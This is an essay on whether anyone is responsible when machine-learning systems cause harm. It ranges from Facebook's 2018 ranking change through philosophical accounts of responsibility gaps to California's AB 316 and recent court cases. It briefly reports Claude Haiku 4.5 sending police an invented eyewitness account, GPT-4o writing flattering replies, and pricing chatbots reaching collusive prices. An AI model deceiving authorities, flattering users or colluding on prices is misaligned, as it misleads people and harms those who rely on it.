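If machine-learning algorithms act autonomously, it follows that no one is responsible when they do harm. Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a good test of this reasoning. The anger it encouraged in politics seems to have been unintended, and internal documents show what staff knew and when.

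### Control and foresight

Someone can be responsible for a harm she could not control when it happened, because responsibility depends on whether she controlled the decision to take the risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she knew she might have one, could weigh the risk, and decided to drive. An army officer who arms a child soldier is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians, even though he cannot direct the child's every shot.

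Facebook's staff could not choose the top post in each of a billion feeds, but they chose the ranking weights and could change them. Responsibility requires only this kind of control, so the premise that it requires control does not excuse them.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that a person has enough foresight to be responsible if she knows what kind of accident could happen. The driver knows that she might have a seizure and hit someone, though not when, where or whom. Users of self-driving cars know, or should know, that the cars may hit cyclists. Ignorance does not excuse them, just as it does not excuse someone who runs a red light because she had never heard of the rule.

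One of Matthias's examples, which Da Silva quotes, fits this reply better than his argument. A system learns to recognise lung cancer in tissue samples. Its makers have taken great care to ensure that it hardly ever misses a cancer, but much less care to prevent false alarms, which can cause patients serious distress and expense. No one can predict which healthy patients will get a false alarm, but the makers decided which mistake mattered more, so they had good reason to expect that some would.

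By spring 2020, when Facebook's leadership declined to extend a partial remedy if this meant losing much engagement, the company knew what kind of harm was occurring, could reduce it, and chose how much of it to accept. Its responsibility in January 2018 is harder to establish, because the platform may have been too complex for the company to foresee the anger. Facebook was probably careless even then, since someone with no knowledge of machine learning could have asked what people would write if insults earned as many points as compliments.

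Makers can also watch what a system does and withdraw it. OpenAI could not have predicted the exact flattering sentences GPT-4o would write, but it noticed the problem within days and restored the previous model. A firm that can do this and doesn't is responsible for that failure as well as for the original decision. This is a serious problem for Matthias's argument, which assumes that makers have no control over a system after its release.

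His defenders can reply that a kind of harm is too easy to foresee. Every car manufacturer knows that people will die in its cars, but we do not hold it responsible for each death. If "something may go wrong" counted as foresight, the condition would excuse nobody. This is a fair reply when the description is very vague, but "this ranking will reward insults" is specific enough to act on. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also concedes that there may be a responsibility gap if the consequences really are unforeseeable.

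A responsibility gap is most plausible when a new kind of harm has not yet been discovered. Fish and colleagues imagine several merchants who let a chatbot set their prices after it assures them that it will not collude. In 2022, a merchant whose customers overpaid as a result could honestly have said that she had no way of knowing. Economists have since published experiments in which language models reach high prices without being told to, and a firm that sells such software has no excuse for not reading them. This kind of gap narrows as evidence accumulates, whereas Matthias thought the problem was inherent in learning machines.

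*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The Facebook case supports separating knowledge from control. In 2018 the company controlled the weights but perhaps knew too little about what they would do, and by 2020 it had both the knowledge and the control.

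### Many hands

In March 1987 a ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people drowned. A crew member had gone to sleep without closing the doors, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light for the captain. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish in proportion to the disaster.

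In 1980, Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, gave the name *problem of many hands* to the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which teams build using other teams' components. She listed three further obstacles to accountability, none of which requires a program that learns: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them.

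Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposedly new responsibility gap reduces to older problems. We face the problem of many hands if we look for responsible individuals, and if we give up on finding them, we have to accept that a collective can be responsible. Which problem we face depends on how we think of the AI's agency.

The ferry case shows that the reduction does not remove the difficulty. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, there was no gap, because several people were responsible and the only problem was finding out who they were and how responsible each was. Similarly, when a pedestrian treads in chewing gum, the person who dropped it is to blame, though she will never learn who it was. Philip Pettit, as Da Silva reports, uses the same ferry as an example of a gap. He thinks that even if we knew everything about the crew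 and managers, their individual shares of blame would add up to less than the disaster calls for.

In another of Pettit's examples, a group reaches a decision that each of its members opposes. In an invented version, three managers are deciding whether to launch a new ranking formula. The firm's rule is to launch if a majority thinks it will help users, a majority thinks it is safe, and a majority thinks the firm can afford it.

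| | Helps users? | Safe? | Affordable? | Would launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the rule requires a launch |

If the launch does harm, all three managers can truthfully say that they opposed it. No machine is involved, so a result that nobody wanted does not by itself show that software has escaped human control. Pettit concludes that we should hold the firm responsible as well as its members, which he regards as the only way to guard against such gaps in responsibility.

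The reduction works well for Facebook, where data scientists, engineers and executives all contributed, and much of the difficulty in assigning blame comes from how many people were involved. It works less well when a lone programmer trains a program with due care, tests it and releases it, and it then does a kind of harm that no one has seen before. Nobody is to blame, even though only one person built the program. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, lists the designers' distance from the eventual outcome separately from the dilution of agency in large teams, which suggests that removing one source of the problem can leave the other.

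Still, most systems that affect many people belong to large firms, not lone programmers. When one of these systems does harm, it is usually worth checking whether the firm neglected a warning before concluding that no one could have known.

### Responsibility in abundance

Contrary to Matthias, Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, usually too many people are responsible rather than none. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but people would rightly be appalled if he said the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

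Under what Kiener calls *strict moral answerability*, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not careless. The engineers, testers, safety consultants and users of a self-driving car all have such duties, so many of them will be answerable after a crash.

Kiener adopts Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility does not divide into smaller shares as more people become involved, so a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the murder. Where each contribution is necessary but not sufficient, as is common in AI, Kiener thinks a smaller contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer for the outcome but does not remove it.

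In the Facebook case, this makes the executives answerable, along with the engineers who set the weights and the data scientists who helped run the system and later warned about it. The data scientists could point to their reports, while the executives would have to explain why they put engagement first. Kiener's approach lets an investigator ask everyone for an account before deciding who was at fault, which seems a sensible order.

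Its weakness is that victims may want something other than an account. Someone who thinks a harm deserves blame will not feel that the gap has closed because fifty people have explained themselves. Kiener replies that an inquiry may reveal fault, in which case blame is still open. If it reveals none, he doubts that blame is needed, and he challenges his opponents to say what it would add once people reliably answer for what they do. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* similarly describes moral responsibility as a flexible process and denies that technology has created a gap in it.

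Kiener admits that abundance creates a practical problem, because no one can call thousands of contributors to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to answer for the harm, so that others could fairly hold her to that commitment. A chief executive is an obvious candidate, though a firm might find it more convenient to have a junior employee volunteer.

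### Four kinds of gap

The dispute about blame and explanation suggests that "responsibility" covers several things, and that one can be missing while others are present. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, distinguishes four gaps. The table gives them as Da Silva summarises them and adds how each applies to Facebook's 2018 change.

| Gap | What is missing | Facebook's ranking change |
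|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is to blame | Small: leaders knew of the harm by 2020 and accepted part of it |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to reflect on their own conduct and explain other people's | Moderate: staff needed months of research to explain the anger |
| Public accountability | Reasons that the public can obtain | Large: outsiders learned the reasons from leaked documents |
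| Active responsibility | People's understanding of how their own actions relate to what the technology does | Large at first, if the platform really was too complex to understand |

The most obvious failure in this case was a lack of public accountability. Parties in Poland and Spain could see that harsh posts did well, but they could not find out how Facebook scored posts or what its researchers had concluded. Facebook had this information and kept it to itself, so the failure had little to do with the program's autonomy.

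Da Silva objects that the four gaps have different causes and may need different remedies, so treating them as parts of one problem risks confusion. A program that explains its decisions could help the public understand them but still leave nobody to blame for a harm. This is a good reason to distinguish the gaps and consider remedies for each separately. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on new technical or legal tools alone. They want designers to build whole systems of people and machines for "meaningful human control", which means aligning them with the relevant human reasons and abilities.

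### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps may exist but deny that they do much harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two purposes of holding people responsible. One is to prevent the harm from happening again, but an engineer can do that by correcting a hiring program that rejects women's applications, even if no one deserves punishment. The other is to affirm the victim's dignity, which people can also do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral.

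John Danaher goes further and argues that a responsibility gap can be desirable. Some decisions are tragic because somebody will suffer whatever the decision-maker does. Handing such a decision to a machine could spare people the anguish of making it, and he thinks this relief is sometimes worth having even if no one is then responsible for the result. The argument is most plausible for real dilemmas, and Facebook did not face one, since it was weighing effects on other people's politics against its own engagement figures.

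Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that responsibility gaps are real but denies that they are new or specific to AI. In her view, the practice of blaming people was already deeply flawed, and the people and agendas behind AI matter more than how opaque or hard to control it is. Peter Königs also holds that the gaps need not trouble us. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already means that something that ought to be there is missing.

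Champagne is right about the meaning of the words, at least on Da Silva's definition, which includes a strong feeling that somebody should bear responsibility. But that feeling can be mistaken. It is more useful to ask what the injured person lacks, because a firm can often provide an explanation, compensation or a change in the system whether or not anyone there deserves blame.

### Machines as moral agents

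Most of Matthias's critics accept his remaining premise, that the machine cannot be responsible. Floridi and Sanders accept it too, but they separate responsibility from *accountability*. They consider an agent accountable if it is the source of a good or bad effect, even if it has no mind. They propose that people censure a program by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it without keeping a copy.

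For a spam filter, this kind of censure is the same as maintenance. Calling the filter "accountable" adds little, except that people can then trace a harm to the software without first finding a guilty human. The program doesn't become a substitute for that human, since Floridi and Sanders do not claim that it deserves blame.

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. They differ from rocks and trees because their designers' and users' intentions are built into how they behave, and for the same reason they never act on intentions of their own. This account fits the feed ranker's objective, since people decided to reward comments, but it fits less well with what the ranker learned about particular readers, which nobody intended. Johnson could reply that the designers intended the ranker to learn something of the sort. That would still connect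 the result to their intentions, but it would not show that they intended the anger.

Carissa Véliz compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), she argues that a being that cannot feel cannot understand what it is to hurt someone, so it is not a moral agent even if it acts like one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches the same conclusion about current machines, on the grounds that blame is pointless unless it can affect its target and nothing suggests that a ranking algorithm minds being blamed. The capacity to suffer is not sufficient for responsibility, since nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase even though it can feel pain.

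In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) draw on Kenneth Himma for the standard view of moral agency. On this view, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and must know basic moral concepts and how to apply them, and both abilities require consciousness. A bear that steals food from campers acts on purpose but lacks these abilities. Formosa and colleagues think that current systems fall well short of moral agency, but they do not rule out a limited moral agent without consciousness in the future.

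The disagreement is therefore about whether a responsible agent must have feelings. If it must, companies do not qualify either, because they do not feel guilt or pain.

### What a responsible firm can do

List, who defends firms as agents, has written a book on the subject with Pettit. Pettit's conditions for holding an agent responsible, as Da Silva summarises them, do not mention feelings:

- The agent faces a choice between options that differ in value, and it makes the choice autonomously.
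- It can judge the value of the options and has access to the evidence it needs.
- It has the control to choose according to its judgment.

Facebook met all the conditions for responsibility when it considered extending the remedy in 2020, because it faced a choice that mattered, its researchers had reported on the harm, and its chief executive could order the change. This makes the company the clearest responsible agent in the case, but it does not excuse its executives.

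The feed ranker fails the second condition. Its choices differ in value, but it cannot judge whether a post is good or bad for anybody, only estimate how likely a reader is to comment. The price-setting program also fails this condition because it evaluates only profit.

An LLM agent is a harder case. A current model can explain clearly why it is wrong to give the police false evidence about a murder, but it is uncertain whether such judgments control what the model does. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account, apparently without anyone asking it to deceive them. One lapse does not prove that a system lacks control, since people also do things they know to be wrong. To show that a model meets the third condition, researchers would need to find that its moral judgments reliably guide its actions across many situations, and that its behaviour changes accordingly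 when those judgments change. Researchers could test this, so the conditions do not permanently exclude software.

According to Da Silva, List proposes a fallback for AI systems that cannot meet the conditions. The law could require some person or firm to accept strict liability for such a system, which means paying for the harm regardless of fault. This would compensate victims, but Da Silva points out that, strictly speaking, it leaves the moral gap open, because treating a person as if she were responsible does not make her so.

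Even a machine that met every condition would not necessarily relieve its makers of responsibility. Chan and colleagues compare the makers to employers, who can be negligent in hiring an employee even if she is also guilty.

### Personhood for practical purposes

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think philosophers waste their time asking whether a machine is a person by nature. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities assign to solve problems, and they argue that a community can assign some of these without the others. A machine could be able to make contracts and be subject to penalties without having a vote or being thought conscious.

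One example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. No responsible person can be found. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, because a ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and, if no owner appears to defend it, sell it to pay the claim. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's money or shut down its software.

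Leibo and colleagues also draw on Roman law, under which a slave could do business with a separate fund, the *peculium*, and the owner was liable only up to the value of that fund. They suggest that AI agents could be required to hold registered capital or insurance. As in Rome, if the agent's fund is smaller than the damage, the victim bears the rest, which gives a firm that wants to take large risks cheaply a reason to assign them to a poorly funded agent.

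Another acknowledged difficulty is that a penalised agent might copy itself and return under a new name. People cannot easily change their bodies and acquaintances, so punishment tends to reach the right person. Institutions would have to create a similarly fixed identity for software.

The proposal is most convincing for agents with no identifiable owner, the case Leibo and colleagues stress. They also think that holding owners responsible for their agents would not be enough, because owners may argue that they did not control or foresee particular decisions. But this is Matthias's excuse, and it is no stronger when an owner makes it. When a firm profits from a system, as Facebook did from its ranker, giving the software legal personality would mostly let the firm shift blame to the software.

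### An impossibility theorem

A more ambitious argument for a gap appeared in April 2026. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe groups of people and AI agents and prove that, under certain conditions, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can satisfy four requirements:

- Attributability: only those whose actions affect an outcome can be responsible for it.
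- Foreseeability: a participant's share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability with which it could foresee that type of outcome, given what it did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be larger than some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to one.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that contains at least one human and one machine, each influencing the next. Every machine has an autonomy score, which is the product of two numbers: how much of its behaviour comes from its own policy instead of a human-approved one, and how much of what it believes is hidden from the people supervising it. If Λ is the lowest score of any machine in such a loop, then nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. With *n* participants in the smallest loop, their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), so completeness is impossible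 if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

For example, suppose two people and one machine form a loop, 90% of the machine's behaviour comes from its own policy, and 80% of its beliefs are hidden. The machine's score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so each participant can foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 0.28. Their three shares add up to 0.84, so nobody holds the remaining 16% of the responsibility.

None of the paper's three main worked examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading programs 0.621, against a limit of about 0.667 for both. The third example, a set of AI tools for elected officials, has no feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga get an impossible case by raising the trading programs' autonomy until the score reaches 0.70. They also test 3,000 randomly generated groups, which they say checks that the model is consistent but not that it describes real organisations.

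The proof also assumes that each machine's policy is a mixture of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part, or something close to it. A participant must be able to foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it affects that outcome. Influences around a loop must die down and settle into a single equilibrium, which excludes the runaway feedback that makes some feeds and markets worrying.

The foreseeability requirement is the least plausible part. A man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger dies. The man could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so by this rule he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility and no one bears the rest, even though the case involves no AI or feedback loop. Deliberately running a risk can make someone fully responsible for the result, however unlikely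 it was, so the rule mistakenly equates the probability of an outcome with a share of the blame for it. The paper avoids such cases below its threshold only by assuming that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least one.

Completeness is also doubtful, because it treats responsibility as a fixed total divided into shares. If Kiener and Zimmerman are right that several people can each be fully responsible, the shares need not add up to one, which removes the contradiction. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the contradiction also disappears if people ask only whether the group as a whole caused the outcome.

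The theorem also depends on there being outcomes that only members of the loop can affect. A firm that can retrain a program or switch it off affects whatever the program does, so leaving the firm out of the diagram excludes the most obvious candidate for responsibility before the calculation starts. The argument still supports the modest and believable point that when people and autonomous programs keep reacting to one another, each becomes worse at predicting the result. That is a reason to watch the whole loop, as Facebook's researchers were able to do.

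### How people divide the blame

People who hear about a harm will blame somebody, whatever philosophers conclude, and their judgments affect how much pressure firms face. Experiments suggest that people readily blame machines. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite research by Noh (2025), who found that ordinary people often attribute moral agency to AI while denying that it is conscious. This view is closer to Floridi and Sanders's than to Véliz's.

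People who blame a machine sometimes, but not always, blame the company less. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues described companies whose hiring discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, largely because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. In both versions, the women lost the same jobs, and the company chose the algorithm just as it would have chosen a recruiter.

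This experiment compared an algorithm with a human, so it does not show whether describing the same algorithm differently changes whom people hold responsible. Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), after a portrait made with AI sold at auction for more than $400,000. Some participants read a text that described the software as a tool the artist used, while others read one that described it as an agent that created the work. The agent wording led people to assign more responsibility to the AI and less to the artist.

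The result supports Airoldi's worry that stressing a system's autonomy can help people disclaim control, but it is only indirect evidence about firms. The artist in the study was the software's user, and readers who credit a clever machine may also give more credit, or more blame, to the company that built it. The best test would describe Facebook's ranking algorithm as an agent to some people and as a tool to others, then ask both groups how much the company was to blame.

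### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. The front of a car has a crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they made fatal mistakes. Much of the public discussion was about those mistakes. Elish does not deny them, but she points out that automation had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when flying was especially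 difficult.

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, found a similar pattern with cars. Participants were asked about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that the public may therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

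A popular remedy for responsibility gaps is to limit a system's autonomy by always keeping a human "in the loop". Porter, Ryan and colleagues describe this remedy and draw attention to how it can affect the nearest human operator. Someone whose LLM agent asks her to approve forty actions a day will soon approve them without reading them. If one is a disastrous purchase, the records will include her approval, but not the fact that the developer designed the requests to look alike, or that checking each one properly would have taken longer than doing the task herself.

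Putting a human in the loop closes a gap in responsibility only if that person has the time, information and authority to overrule the algorithm. Facebook's data scientists had the information but not the authority, so it would have been unreasonable to blame them for a ranking they had tried to change.

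## How the law attributes what algorithms do

When someone sues over what a program did, a judge or jury has to decide whether a company must pay, even if nobody has settled what an agent is. Courts have mostly fitted learning systems into older legal categories, including products, delegated work and speech. The choice of category can decide the case, and each category rests on a different assumption about the algorithm.

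### A chatbot as part of a website

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights to his grandmother's funeral. It told him that he could pay the full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada required passengers to apply before the flight, so it refused him the discount and argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct rules. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316*, 2025).

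The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes a passage in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and news reports often attribute that description to the airline. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page.

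The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an agent, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. The comparison with a static page is also imperfect, since a person can check a page before publishing it, whereas a modern chatbot composes a new answer each time. But that difference matters more to the airline's staff than to the passenger, whom the airline had invited to rely on both. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide how independently the chatbot worked. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, though California's lawmakers often cited this one as an example.

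### California's ban on blaming the machine

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" AI alleged to have caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of another person or entity (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025).

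Suppose a rental company in Sacramento uses an LLM agent to answer its tenants. A tenant reports a smell of gas, the agent replies that the repair can wait until Monday, and the building explodes on Sunday. The table shows how the law would probably treat four arguments the company might make.

| The company's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided this by itself, so we are not liable | No |
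| The tenant never read the reply, so it changed nothing | Yes: causation |
| No careful company could have foreseen such advice | Yes: foreseeability |
| The developer knew of this fault and did not warn us | Yes: another company's fault |

The first and third arguments are similar. A company barred from arguing that "the agent acted on its own" may still argue that "nobody could have predicted what the agent would do", which is much of what people mean when they call a system autonomous. An earlier committee analysis, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, expressed the hope of stopping defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude relevant evidence altogether. Amendments of 2 September 2025 then clarified which defences and evidence remained available,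 according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

If a company carelessly leaves a gas valve unlocked and a stranger deliberately opens it, a court may decide that the stranger's free choice breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the explosion. AB 316 prevents a company from arguing that its own software broke the chain in the same way. The law also seems to assign the software no share of the fault, since only persons and entities that can be sued receive shares.

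The law acknowledges that AI can be autonomous. It defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis by calling the ability to learn and act autonomously the hallmark of AI. Later in the same analysis, the committee called AI systems tools and "not responsible actors". These statements are compatible if autonomy means unattended, learned or unpredictable behaviour, and responsibility requires something more. Even the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, used the language of agency when the governor signed the bill. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her as saying that AI "has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

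AB 316 may change few outcomes for now. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defence it forbids. The plaintiff also still has to prove every element of the case, so TechNet's fear that the bill would create strict liability looks mistaken. Utah had already adopted a narrower rule in 2024, under which a business accused of breaking certain consumer laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement.

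AB 316 could matter more as LLM agents take on longer tasks. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who was acting outside her duties, and the Assembly committee wondered whether the owners of "rogue AI" would try the same argument. AB 316 appears to block that argument, which would make it harder for a company to avoid liability for its software than for its employees.

### A verdict about design

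On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had made her mental health worse. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta was responsible for 70% and YouTube's owner, Google, for the rest.

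Negligence does not require intent to harm, so it suits effects that designers did not intend, but punitive damages require more. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, a notice from a plaintiffs' law firm, the judge agreed that Meta had shown conscious disregard for children's safety. On this finding, Meta knew it was risking the harm, rather than being surprised by what a learning system did.

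The case depended on whether the harm came from the platforms' design or from what other people had posted on them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta argued the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

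On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 does not cover the companies' own design choices, and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told to disregard content. In a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), she found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports a similar finding about YouTube. Both companies filed appeals in July. A decision may take about a year and a half, which one of AB 316's sponsors gave as the median length of a California appeal.

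The line between design and content is fairly clear for autoplay, which works the same way whatever the video shows and need not learn anything. It is much less clear for a feed ranker, because its design is a way of choosing content. If a ranker learns that a girl lingers on videos about dieting and shows her more of them, the harm depends on both the ranker and the videos. An attribution test could compare her feed with and without ranking, but much of the difference might come from the ranker and the videos together. The verdict therefore supports treating a platform as a badly designed product more than it supports treating its algorithm as the thing that did the harm.

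No second Los Angeles jury has tested the theory. The next trial was to hear two teenagers' claims, but Meta settled with both by 30 October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Three days later, Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snapchat's owner had settled too. A California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

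In August Meta also settled with nearly every US state for up to about $18 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a court-enforceable two-hour daily limit for most teenagers. Schulze (2026) reports that young users will also get the option of a non-personalised feed. These terms regulate the product but do not establish what its ranking algorithm caused.

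### Whose speech is a recommendation?

A different line of American cases concerns whether a platform is itself speaking when its algorithm recommends a post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority said that a platform that compiles other people's posts according to its own standards is, much like a newspaper editor, engaged in expression protected by the First Amendment. It expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' online behavior.

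Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority and wrote separately about that gap. In her view, if staff decide which views to exclude and an algorithm carries out their decision, the choice is still theirs. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like, or about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which posts qualify. In such cases, it may be that no human being with constitutional rights has made an expressive choice.

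Barrett's distinction would divide the invented feed ranker in two. Staff chose to count a comment five times as much as a like, though that choice is hardly an opinion about either post. Training supplied the prediction that put post B first for one reader. The more of the ranking that comes from training, the harder it is to describe the feed as the firm's message. Her doubt thus makes learned behaviour legally significant, whereas AB 316, which addresses a different question, mostly does not.

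Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, died attempting a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the challenge to Nylah. The Third Circuit reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own expression, then a recommendation is its own speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video through a search.

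The reasoning assumes that TikTok's ranking expressed TikTok's judgment, a question *Moody* left open for feeds that follow users' behaviour. Even if it did, a feed could be protected expression and still consist of information provided by others, just as a bookseller's choice of books can be her own expression even though every book contains someone else's words. The Fourth Circuit took something like this view in *M.P. v. Meta* in 2025, when the daughter of a man murdered in the Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The court treated the ranking of users' posts as part of publishing them, and held that Section 230 barred her claims.

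Platforms benefit if a feed counts as their own speech when a state tries to regulate it, and as other people's speech when an injured user sues. Neither description makes the algorithm a speaker. The dispute is over whether its output is the firm's speech or the users', and Barrett adds that some of it may be nobody's speech.

Chatbots make that possibility more pressing, because their words do not come from another user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let claims about defects in the app go ahead.

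### When a software company is an agent

In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on another's behalf and with her authority. This meaning appears in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

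American anti-discrimination law covers employers and their agents, but Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent, because employers had delegated to it the traditional hiring task of deciding whom to reject. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by its own criteria, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

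On this theory the agent is the company, not its program. But to reach that result, the judge had to look at what the program did. Workday would resemble the maker of a spreadsheet if the program only applied the employer's rules, but it has taken over some of the employer's work if the program recommends some candidates and rejects others using patterns it has learned. The software's independence is thus a reason for the court to hold its designer responsible, whereas in Matthias's argument it was a reason to excuse the designer.

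In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could join, and that July she extended it to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. These preliminary rulings did not establish that the software discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination had already failed, but he can still argue *disparate impact*, which requires showing that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. This test suits learning systems well because a court can ask why older applicants fared worse without first finding prejudice in the program or its makers.

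### Pricing software and the missing agreement

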